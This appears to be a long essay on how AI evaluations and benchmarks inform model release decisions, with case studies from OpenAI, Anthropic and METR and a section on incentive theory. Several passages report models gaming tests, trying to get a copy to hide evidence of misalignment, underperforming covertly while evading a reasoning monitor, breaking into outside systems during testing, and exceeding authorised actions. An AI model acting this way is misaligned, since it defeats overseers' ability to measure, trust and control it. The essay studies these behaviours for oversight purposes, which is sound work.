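Even with complete reporting on a model, an employer wouldn't know what her staff will do with it. They might ignore the model, rely on it too much or spend an hour correcting its work. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) argue that decision-makers have plenty of evidence from controlled tests and some from individual pilots, but little that they can compare across many workplaces over time. To provide such evidence, Schwartz and Waters have proposed the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University.

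FRAME plans to have thousands of people work remotely through realistic scenarios with commercial AI systems. Its software would record whether people use the AI's answers, overrule them, or give up and go back to their old way of working. Participants would also describe what happened in their own words. Scripted chatbot sessions would cover the same scenarios without people. In one of Schwartz and Waters' examples, a transport company wants to know which steps in planning routes and notifying customers can run without a dispatcher. A step that works in the scripted sessions but causes trouble for participants probably still needs a dispatcher.

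FRAME would turn the results into indicators such as how much work people have to redo, how often they rely too heavily on the AI, and whether some groups have to work harder for the same outcome. The white paper, from March 2026, reports no trial results and doesn't settle the exact formulas for the indicators. In METR's first trial with software developers, the developers took longer with AI than benchmark scores would have suggested. This supports Schwartz and Waters' complaint, but it doesn't show that FRAME's method would have predicted the slowdown.

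The plan is also further from real use than its name suggests. Participants would do recreated tasks, without a manager, a backlog or customers who might complain later. On RAND's ladder, this is closer to an uplift study than a field study. Everyone in the scenarios and the scripted sessions would have access to the AI, so FRAME would need another group working without it to show whether a tool saves time.

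FRAME could test its service fairly by publishing predictions about a few products before several employers adopt them. After six months, it could compare its predictions with how many employees still used each product and how much work they had to redo. If the predictions were more accurate than those a buyer could make from benchmark scores and a short pilot, other buyers would have a reason to pay for the service. Schwartz and Waters plan to let sponsors pay for trials and pose questions, while the university's policies govern the methods and what FRAME publishes.

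### Large questions and small tests

Some people need answers about AI in general, for example to plan a workforce or write a law that will last ten years. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes how tests might help with such questions. Epoch AI builds benchmarks, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is fairly open about the limits. The table summarises its list and adds one or two limits.

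| Question | What a benchmark can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI do my job? | Whether AI can finish large projects, such as rebuilding a software package | Whether it can handle a messy, open-ended job |
| Is AI improving where it could soon matter to the economy? | Progress in hacking, operating a computer or guiding a factory repair | How fast and reliable it must be before many people adopt it |
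| Is the gap between leading and trailing models the same in every field? | Whether trailing models lag further behind outside popular fields such as coding | How much money the leaders can make from the gap |
| Why do scores on different benchmarks rise together? | How closely the scores are related | Whether the cause is a general ability or separate training for each field |
| Can AI do AI research? | How well it does parts of the work | Whether it could do the whole job inside a leading company |
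| Can AI learn while it works? | Whether it improves over repeated attempts at a long game | Whether it would improve at other tasks |
| How much does longer thinking help? | How scores rise with more computing | Whether a better method would raise them further |
| How far does training by trial and reward carry over to new tasks? | Results on unfamiliar tasks, such as puzzles from an undisclosed game | How well AI does on tasks that are hard to check |
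| Can AI have new ideas? | Whether it solves problems no human has solved | Whether people judge the idea to be new, and what it leads to |

Benchmarks are most useful for the third question, which is about how models rank and how far apart they are, and less useful for the first. Epoch AI expects that tests of whole jobs may have to be repeated case studies, and its favourite example is a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. A single café can't give a success rate, but it could show a business owner which parts of the job go wrong.

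Realism and cost are the biggest problems for benchmarks of AI research. The most important work happens inside a few companies, and outsiders see too little of it to know exactly which tasks to imitate. Experiments at a realistic scale also need many expensive chips. An outside tester can build small versions of the tasks, but these may leave out the choices that make large experiments hard. A forecaster could still use the scores as an early warning, but a government deciding whether AI has begun to speed up its own development would probably learn more from access to company records.

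Whether models improve at a task by repeating it matters for every pre-release test. If they do, a score from a model's first few days may understate what it can do after a month with a customer. Epoch AI tested this by having models play a long board game repeatedly, and they have so far shown little or no improvement. That is mildly reassuring, but a release manager worried about hacking would want the same test run with hacking tasks.

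Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even in different subjects, which is why Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks into one index. METR's time horizon also tracked the index closely until models outgrew it. If a funder can already predict how models will rank on a proposed benchmark, running it will add little to what decision-makers know. New benchmarks are worth more when there is a good chance that the results will be surprising, or when the level of performance matters and nobody can infer it from older scores.

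### The dispute over Cybench and RE-Bench

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for better capability tests praised Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions, and RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems from METR. The reader who objected to the call argued that nobody could draw conclusions relevant to decisions from such tests. He thought people could respond properly without knowing more about what current models can do. He also thought that AI companies' safety policies, which set out what a company will do when a model reaches a certain ability, were mostly for show, so basing them on better tests would achieve little.

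The funder replied that hacking and machine learning engineering are central to two of the main threats, and that the benchmarks are useful but imperfect proxies for those skills. Companies' safety policies and proposals for regulation already draw on the scores. The funder didn't claim that anyone could work out exactly what to do from the scores, and agreed that the tests would have to become harder and more robust before people could rely on them. It also said companies weren't the main audience, and voluntary policies shouldn't decide such matters in the long run.

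This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company can include a score in its safety policy and still act as it would have without the score, in which case the score had no value for that decision. But the critic's claim is so broad that a single case in which a Cybench result led a company to add a safeguard would refute it.

Companies could supply the evidence by writing down, before each test, what they would do without the result and what they would do at each possible score. Afterwards they would publish the score and what they did. If they followed their original plan in all of ten releases, the critic would have a strong case, at least about those companies. If two or three of the scores changed the plan, the benchmarks had some influence.

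To judge whether that influence was good, testers could then check whether models that do well on Cybench also do well against realistic company networks, and whether those models help people of ordinary skill break in. If Cybench scores predicted neither, a company that relied on them might add safeguards to the wrong models. Testing the critic's complaint that safety policies don't work would require different evidence, such as the results of attacks on the safeguards and records of real incidents.

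The funder had also hoped that good benchmarks would bring sceptics and worried experts closer together, which is fairly easy to check. Before the next hard hacking benchmark comes out, someone could ask twenty people from each side how likely they think a catastrophic AI-assisted cyberattack is, and how a high or low score would change their estimate. If hardly anyone expects to change their estimate in either case, the money should go to a different test.

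## How test results have entered release decisions

AI companies rarely publish what they would have done if a test score had been different. The best available evidence is usually the *system card*, a report on tests and safeguards that a developer releases with a model. A few system cards explain a release decision well enough for a reader to work out which result mattered and whether a better test would have changed it. Most of this evidence comes from the companies that made the decisions, and they have an interest in looking careful.

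### Precaution in biology

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use a computer by itself. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached that threshold, but it applied the High safeguards anyway.

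The test results were mixed. On 350 questions about virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it set a new high among OpenAI's models but scored below the median expert's 42%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, chose ten questions that required a thorough literature search and that OpenAI's o3 model usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven experts spent three to five hours each with a version that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students, but that beginners would still need laboratory skills. They also thought its mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months.

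OpenAI acted because its previous models had already been close to the High threshold, and a series of minor improvements could take a model over it without any one of them looking important.

A more precise score wouldn't have helped OpenAI much, because even knowing that the agent's true score on faulty procedures was exactly 41% wouldn't have told it what a novice could do with the agent's help. A trial with novices measures that directly, and Hong and colleagues' trial was under way that same summer. But its results came out seven months after OpenAI's decision and were too uncertain to settle the question.

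AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* pointed out that OpenAI was, for the first time, relying on its safeguards to argue that a model was safe. This made tests of the safeguards more valuable than another biology score. In *Risky Business*, the biosecurity group NTI praised OpenAI's decision as a precaution other developers should copy. Anthropic had done much the same two months earlier with Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of its *System card*, Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. OpenAI later made the same decision again for GPT-5.

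Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests because the filters were stopping too much legitimate work. Anthropic kept the blocks on work with obvious dangers, such as virology and toxicology. A study that shows a model isn't dangerous can therefore be valuable even after a developer has added safeguards, because the developer could then relax them.

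OpenAI hasn't had such a result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published fourteen months after ChatGPT agent came out, still classifies the company's newest model as High in biology as a precaution. OpenAI adds that laboratory trials may eventually change this. The decision drew on four tests:

| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
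| Virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Faults in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Faults in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper estimate. On the practical knowledge test, whether Astra is above the threshold depends on this choice. The scores with and without it differ by 16 of the 60 questions, or about 27 points, while the standard error is about 6 points. Running the test on a version of the model that doesn't refuse would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than adding questions would. OpenAI thinks two of the three tests Astra passed may be saturated, and it is considering retiring them. It would probably have kept the safeguards in any case, since its previous models already had them.

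### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The scoring rule made an even bigger difference when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

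| How METR counts cheating | Length of task Sol completes half the time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were designed to take at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 when they put on boots. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

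METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of the best existing models. It didn't believe Sol would enable fully automated AI research, or that Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based these judgments on scores from other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

The trend in METR's earlier results counts against the highest figure. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic began using internally in February, was the first model to score above 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to 270 takes about four doublings, or around 17 months at the pace METR had measured since 2023, and Sol came only about four months after Mythos Preview. But nobody knows how far above 16 hours Mythos Preview was, and a trend can't rule out a sudden jump, which is one of the main things pre-release tests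 are meant to detect. The benchmark scores are therefore the more important evidence, but they came from the company whose model METR was assessing, and METR's report doesn't list them.

Longer tasks that are harder to cheat on would have given METR a better estimate, but probably wouldn't have changed its conclusion about fully automated research. A better estimate might have mattered more for a lower threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) says Sol didn't reach even the High threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's published conclusion concerned only the higher Critical threshold, so it doesn't confirm that claim.

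METR also looked at information from OpenAI about Sol's misbehaviour inside the company. In some incidents, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might be more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. An ordinary pre-release test can't distinguish a better-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour better. METR says that telling them apart takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

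The report is one of the few outside accounts of a release, but it isn't fully independent. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. That right may have covered the conclusion about automated research if the benchmark scores were still confidential. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

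### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on August 7. The night before, after several days of internal tests, the company had concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical-level hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

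Before it had settled the question, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training.

OpenAI gathered more evidence over the next three and a half weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. More runs would have been pointless, and the score was suspect because in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different published flaw from memory instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

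Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it gave an ordinary user account full control of the operating system. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold. The decision still took some judgment because the definition requires "many" systems, but the expert tests matched the definition much more closely than ExploitBench did.

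These more realistic tests were valuable largely because a reassuring result could have changed OpenAI's plans. The company was already preparing for a Critical model. If Astra had failed against the browser and the operating system, OpenAI could have released it sooner and with fewer restrictions. The results instead gave the company good reason to continue with the stricter plan, in which only a small group of testers would get Astra's advanced hacking abilities at first.

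Once OpenAI had judged Astra to be Critical, the release depended mainly on the model's safeguards and conduct. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and Sol 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and separate filters would stop some that get past the model. A release manager would therefore want to know how long a determined attacker needs to get through every layer. On September 1, two days before the release, OpenAI was still running a new round of attacks to find weaknesses.

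To test conduct, OpenAI drew on a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test. It gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. METR had said that this kind of improvement could be ambiguous. On September 9, OpenAI updated the system card to say that not observing failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings.

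Low capability scores have a similar weakness, since a model might underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do this covertly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect secret underperformance by Astra. Astra was following instructions, so the test doesn't show that it would underperform unprompted. But the test does make reassuring results less certain, including OpenAI's finding that Astra is below High in AI self-improvement.

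### A release stopped by conduct

Less than four weeks after Astra's release, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the new model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. A higher or lower score for hacking or research wouldn't have addressed that problem.

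OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the results, so outsiders can't tell how often the model overstepped, how serious the cases were, or whether the monitors that watch customers' agents would have stopped it. If the monitors caught every case quickly, a release might have been defensible, but when OpenAI introduced them for Astra, it said they couldn't replace good alignment.

The decision fits Hardy and colleagues' finding that bad results influence people more than good ones. For the same reason, a more realistic conduct test could be very useful to OpenAI. If the next version passes the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, the company will have to decide how much to trust that result.

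### One threshold crossed and one not

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significantly helping someone with a basic technical background make known weapons, and CB-2 covers new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

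Anthropic based its CB-2 decision for Opus 5.5 largely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. The two models' performance differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. The evidence on Mythos 5.1 came largely from a few experts who judged its ideas, plans and technical advice. If they misjudged that model, Anthropic may be wrong about both. Anthropic would probably learn more from additional experts or an outside review than from extra runs of an automated test.

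Anthropic's choice of safeguards depended on how the models compared as well as on which of the two thresholds they had crossed. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that it also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. Yet Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards, which limit some legitimate biology research that could also be misused. Anthropic thinks Sonnet 5.5 is well below Opus 5.5 in the abilities needed to develop new weapons.

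Small errors in such a comparison can matter. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of an earlier model, Zvi asked why Fable 5 needed stronger biology filters if Opus 5 didn't. Opus 5 had looked slightly better at virology than Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's explanation was that Opus 5 spent too much effort checking its own work and misjudged the scope of tasks.

Anthropic did less testing on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that it released in October. Because Haiku 5.5 wasn't among the most capable models, Anthropic used only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons and left out those with human experts and participants. Haiku 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test about RNA, but it struggled to use its predictions to design anything. Leaving out the human tests seems sensible, because Anthropic was going to apply CB-1 safeguards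 anyway, and Haiku 5.5 would have needed more only if the automated results were badly wrong.

Greater precision could be more useful for Anthropic's threshold on AI research. One of Anthropic's reasons for putting Opus 5.5 below the threshold was that internal measures didn't show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. METR's field study at Anthropic estimated a speed-up of about that size. Both findings can be true, because METR's estimate includes speed-up from other causes and covers models that Anthropic hadn't released. But METR's interval includes values well below and well above a doubling, so a narrower estimate could change the classification.

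### How policy changes what a test is worth

By early 2026 Anthropic was having trouble getting a clear yes or no from its tests. According to Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company could no longer use its planned tests to rule out dangerous autonomy in research, and relied on a survey of its employees instead. Zvi agreed with the decision to release Opus 4.6 but thought "the system for that has broken down".

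Later that month Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under the new version it would do so only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. *Section 2*, a third-party guide to one of Anthropic's system cards, adds that the new policy puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall judgment of risk, which Anthropic publishes in regular Risk Reports.

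This changes the value of a test even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a test will show a model to be too dangerous for the existing safeguards. Under the old pledge, the test would lead to a pause 10% of the time. If Anthropic has a 30% chance of being far enough ahead, and its lead doesn't depend on the result, the test now leads to a pause only 3% of the time, so it is worth less than a third as much for deciding whether to pause. The test may still lead to stronger filters or limited access. Information about competitors' models also becomes more valuable, because Anthropic needs it to judge whether it is ahead.

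The case for the change is that if one company stops alone, less careful competitors may take the lead and the world may be no safer. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic weighs its risks against the benefits of its presence at the frontier, such as making safety practices workable and informing the public about AI. A pledge that a company would break under pressure is also worth little, and replacing it with a more realistic one is at least more honest.

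Transformer (2026) called its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. The new condition is weakest in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. If small gains can add up to a serious danger, as OpenAI argued about ChatGPT agent, a company that mostly compares each model with the last one may never see a change big enough to make it stop. A fixed threshold guards against this as long as the company doesn't change it.

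Anthropic has also updated its thresholds for AI research and new weapons, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026). ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the CB-2 threshold used to be about helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. It now applies to models that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it could affect a close decision. In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it hadn't crossed CB-2. Under the old wording, that finding might have been enough to cross it. Comparing CB-2 decisions over time therefore requires knowing which wording applied.

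Test results can also lead to action that the policy doesn't require. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it assessed under version 3.0, only to selected partners for defensive security work. According to *Section 1* of the same guide, Anthropic restricted access because of the model's hacking ability, not because the policy required it.

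## Why effort goes to what is easy to score

Some of the tests that mattered most in these releases are hard to turn into a score. For example, Anthropic's decision about the risk of new chemical and biological weapons depended largely on a few specialists' opinions of a model's ideas. An evaluator who organises work like that may have little to show a reviewer or funder, whereas one who publishes a benchmark has a score that anyone can compare. Economists worked out long ago that people in this position tend to put more effort into work that is easy to measure.

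### Paying for what an employer can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. One example was a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills in the exam. Both could be right, because a bonus affects how a teacher divides her time as well as how hard she works. It can also tempt her to cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her rating.

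In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't much mind how they divide it. Suppose a tester is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary. Her employer asks her to spend 20 hours on benchmark scores and 20 on finding out whether a model's safeguards hold. He can count the scores, but he can't judge the quality of her safeguard testing. If he adds a bonus for each score, every hour on safeguards costs her money, so she moves all 40 hours to scores and perhaps works a few more. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if the job is worth nothing without the unmeasurable task, the best contract has no bonus at all.

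That result depends on the tasks competing for the same time. If work on one task makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured task can help both. When the employer can measure only the first of two tasks, and the worker still does some of each, the best bonus is:

bonus = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on each task, r is the worker's aversion to risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. C₁₁ and C₂₂ show how quickly each task becomes more tiring, and C₁₂ shows how much work on one makes the other harder. If everything except C₁₂ equals 1, the best bonus is 0.5 when the tasks don't affect each other. It falls to 0.29 when they compete (C₁₂ = 0.5) and rises to 0.86 when they help each other (C₁₂ = −0.5).

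Rewarding a team for building a scored hacking test could also help it test the safeguards, because the team might later use the test's realistic network to attack them. Rewarding the team for writing more multiple-choice questions probably wouldn't help with this.

### Benchmarks as a kind of bonus

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapted this model to benchmarks. The benchmark's designer takes the place of the employer, and an AI laboratory takes the place of the worker. The designer first publishes a weight for each item. The laboratory then decides how much to spend on different kinds of training. It wants a high score, but it dislikes the cost and the risk that an expensive training run won't pay off. The designer wants the weights that do society the most good after subtracting the laboratory's costs and a charge for the risk it bears.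 Those weights are:

v* = (M + rS)⁻¹Mw

Here w is the social value of improving each item, S is the noise in the results, and r is the laboratory's aversion to risk. M is improvability, or how far expected scores rise when the designer gives an item more weight. It accounts for training that improves several items at once.

With a single item, the formula becomes v* = xw/(x + rs), where x is improvability and s is noise. The table uses x = 4 and r = 1. The last two columns set w to 1 and show the total benefit to society after costs and risk.

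| Noise | Best weight | Benefit at the best weight | Benefit if the weight equals w |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 0.8w | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| s = 12 | 0.25w | 0.5 | −4 |

This model lends support to critics of benchmarks. Most benchmarks average their items, so an item with no social value gets the same weight as any other. If that weight is 1 and s is 1, the laboratory will still raise its expected score on the item by 4 points, and society will lose 2.5 in wasted effort and risk.

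It also supports people who prefer precise tests, because giving less weight to a messy, realistic test may be sensible. At the higher noise level, weighting a noisy item by its full social value does more harm than leaving it out. A noisy item would have to be 3.2 times as valuable as a precise one to deserve the same weight.

But testers can often reduce the noise. Cutting it from 12 to 1 raises the benefit by 1.1, from 0.5 to 1.6. The gain is proportional to the square of the item's value, w, so the same cut in noise for an item with a tenth of the value adds only 0.011. Money spent on precision therefore does the most good on valuable questions that people avoid because the results are noisy. It can't remove all the noise, though, because some comes from the training itself.

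The formula is about steering what laboratories build, so it doesn't apply to every test. Nobody wants developers to raise their scores on a test of weapons knowledge, for example, so w and the best weight would both be negative. A negative weight would reward a laboratory for making its model look incapable.

Competition can also reverse the discount for noise. Haupt and colleagues consider two identical laboratories competing for a prize, where only the winner's model goes into use. If the prize is large enough, both laboratories spend too much, and the designer should give noisy items more weight to weaken the race.

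Haupt and colleagues then examined OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice tests. They estimated social value from a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks the workers wanted AI to do and where they wanted to keep people involved. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to match the test items to kinds of work. Assuming AI did each item alone, only 6% of the weighted matches were to work where people welcomed both automation and AI assistance. Between 27% and 29% were to work where people wanted little or no AI.

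Haupt and colleagues compared 317 items on the two measures of workers' wishes, and each of the 52 mathematics items did worse than at least one general-knowledge item. They also found that fine-tuning, which trains a model further on worked examples, was the cheapest way to improve half of the items. For 14%, the cheapest way was more pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and the median cost of improving these was 29 times as high. If all items count equally, a laboratory will therefore tend to work on those that respond to fine-tuning. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, was about three times as noisy as the general-knowledge test MMLU after adjusting for difficulty.

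These results demonstrate the method, but it is too early to set weights from them. The cost estimates come from models with 4 billion parameters and the noise estimates from models with 410 million, both far smaller than leading models. Workers' preferences leave out consumers, students and public safety. The matching is also fairly loose. One example given to Claude treats a puzzle about when three bells will next ring together as partly a test of scheduling work. When GPT-5.2 did the matching instead, the new ranking of items correlated with the original at only 0.67 on one measure and 0.50 on the other. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and don't publish recommended weights. Their cost estimates also only suggest what a laboratory would do, so evidence of what people do has to come from elsewhere.

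### Researchers

Reviewers in some fields push researchers towards leaderboards. In interviews for *The Trust Paradox* (2026), all three participants who worked on language processing said that reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the top-scoring models. Researchers in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy felt no such pressure. The latter said their fields judged work by theoretical guarantees, such as formal proofs. The groups are tiny, but the contrast suggests that the pressure comes from the habits of particular fields. One language researcher, though, looked for subjects that leaderboards covered badly, believing that new research came from there.

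Publication pressure can lower the quality of research even when no one cheats. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument to science, where authors may work on whatever gets a paper accepted and neglect difficult checks. It also cites a model by Smaldino and McElreath in which weaker methods spread through selection by publication, without deliberate misconduct.

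Some evidence is consistent with this. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks. For slightly fewer than half, the creators reported neither an argument nor data to show that the benchmark measured what they claimed. The review establishes that this justification is often missing, but not that publication pressure is the reason.

Cost also affects which benchmarks people use. In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter complains that many people test coding models on HumanEval, a simpler benchmark, because SWE-bench is complex and expensive to run. Reiter works on AI for patients and had tried and failed to get support for a benchmark of emotionally appropriate writing. He thinks such neglect reinforces itself, because an ability without a benchmark seems unimportant, so few people want to fund one.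 That is plausible, but one researcher's difficulty in finding support doesn't establish a pattern.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks evaluation attracts people partly because it is unusually easy to start. He worries that people who feel something must be done about AI risk settle on a new test just to be doing something. He asks of a proposed test whether anyone can measure its subject rigorously, whether the results will be informative over a wide range of abilities, whether the ability is clearly worrying, and whether a result would prompt a useful response. He says he often sees proposals that fail on all four counts, but he gave no figures, so it's hard to say how common they are.

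His last question is close to asking whether a test is decision-relevant. He thinks that if nobody knows what should be done with a result, working that out is often more valuable than building the test. He also expected model releases, demonstrations and alarming incidents to drive action much more than evaluations would. In 2026 the break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to build a new test, which partly supports him. But OpenAI also paused some internal work on Astra because of its own test results. OpenAI had already defined a Critical level of hacking ability, so it was clear how to use those results.

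Ngo's example of a test with limited appeal was one for automated AI research, which he thought worried only people who already feared a catastrophe from AI. One reader replied that many others would start to worry once the automation accelerated. OpenAI and Anthropic now have thresholds for it, although AI companies were probably not the doubters Ngo had in mind.

### Developers

Developers use scores to advertise models as well as to improve them. The clearest case of distorted scores is Meta's Llama 4, released in 2025. Branford and Kraft report that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

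Branford and Kraft also discuss FrontierMath, a math benchmark that OpenAI funded. OpenAI and Epoch AI didn't disclose the arrangement until OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it promoted partly by citing the model's FrontierMath score. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Branford and Kraft think the deal undermined the conditions for a trustworthy test. It was a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems or that o3's score was wrong.

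A developer can also publish a benchmark together with the model that leads it. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a safety test for mental health chatbots, warns that such a model may come first because its developer had access to the test during training. There can be innocent reasons for publishing the two together. The old tests may be too easy for the new model, for example, or it may have an ability that nobody had tested before. A buyer can be more confident in the benchmark once other developers' models have been tested on it.

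Much less is known about whether developers neglect abilities that are hard to score. They probably choose some training examples to resemble popular tests. Branford and Kraft say people assume this about SWE-bench. But there seem to be no public figures on how much effort this diverts from other work. One counterexample is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which Reiter praised for emotional sensitivity that standard benchmarks didn't capture. Customers notice such improvements, which gives developers a reason to make them. That reason is weaker for safeguards that mainly protect people who aren't customers.

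### Funders, officials and journalists

The evidence on funders is the weakest. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) suggests that contributing to a shared set of regional benchmarks would give universities visibility and public institutions soft power. These are selling points in a proposal, and nobody has measured them. A funder might also like benchmarks because it can count them and their users, while advice that persuades an official to drop a bad rule may leave nothing to count.

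Open Philanthropy has spent much more on benchmarks than on studies of real-world impact, which fits this explanation, but the difference could also be because benchmarks cost more to build. METR is a partial counterexample because it depends on donors, yet it has run trials with software developers and let a researcher spend weeks attacking Anthropic's monitors.

Officials need evidence they can compare and defend. Branford and Kraft point to the EU's AI Act, under which high-risk systems will have to meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A benchmark score is a convenient way to show compliance. It isn't clear how much this convenience has influenced the tests officials pay for.

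Journalists have little space and often need one number. Reiter spoke to one who had used MMLU in several articles. The journalist suggested that people are less interested in abilities that standard benchmarks can't assess, though Reiter suspected him of exaggerating to be provocative. Branford and Kraft cite a 2023 Forbes article on GPT-4 beating 90% of people trying to pass the bar exam, a comparison that any reader can grasp. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that a combined score makes change easy to see but hides the choices behind the measurement. Journalists' use of such numbers is easy to document, but we can only guess whether their articles lead anyone to fund different tests.

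### Goodhart's law

Rewards can also change what a score means. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down when people used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave *Goodhart's law* its familiar form, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to benchmarks. A score is useful only while it rises and falls with the ability it is meant to measure, and developers weaken that link when they train on the test's items or report only their best results.

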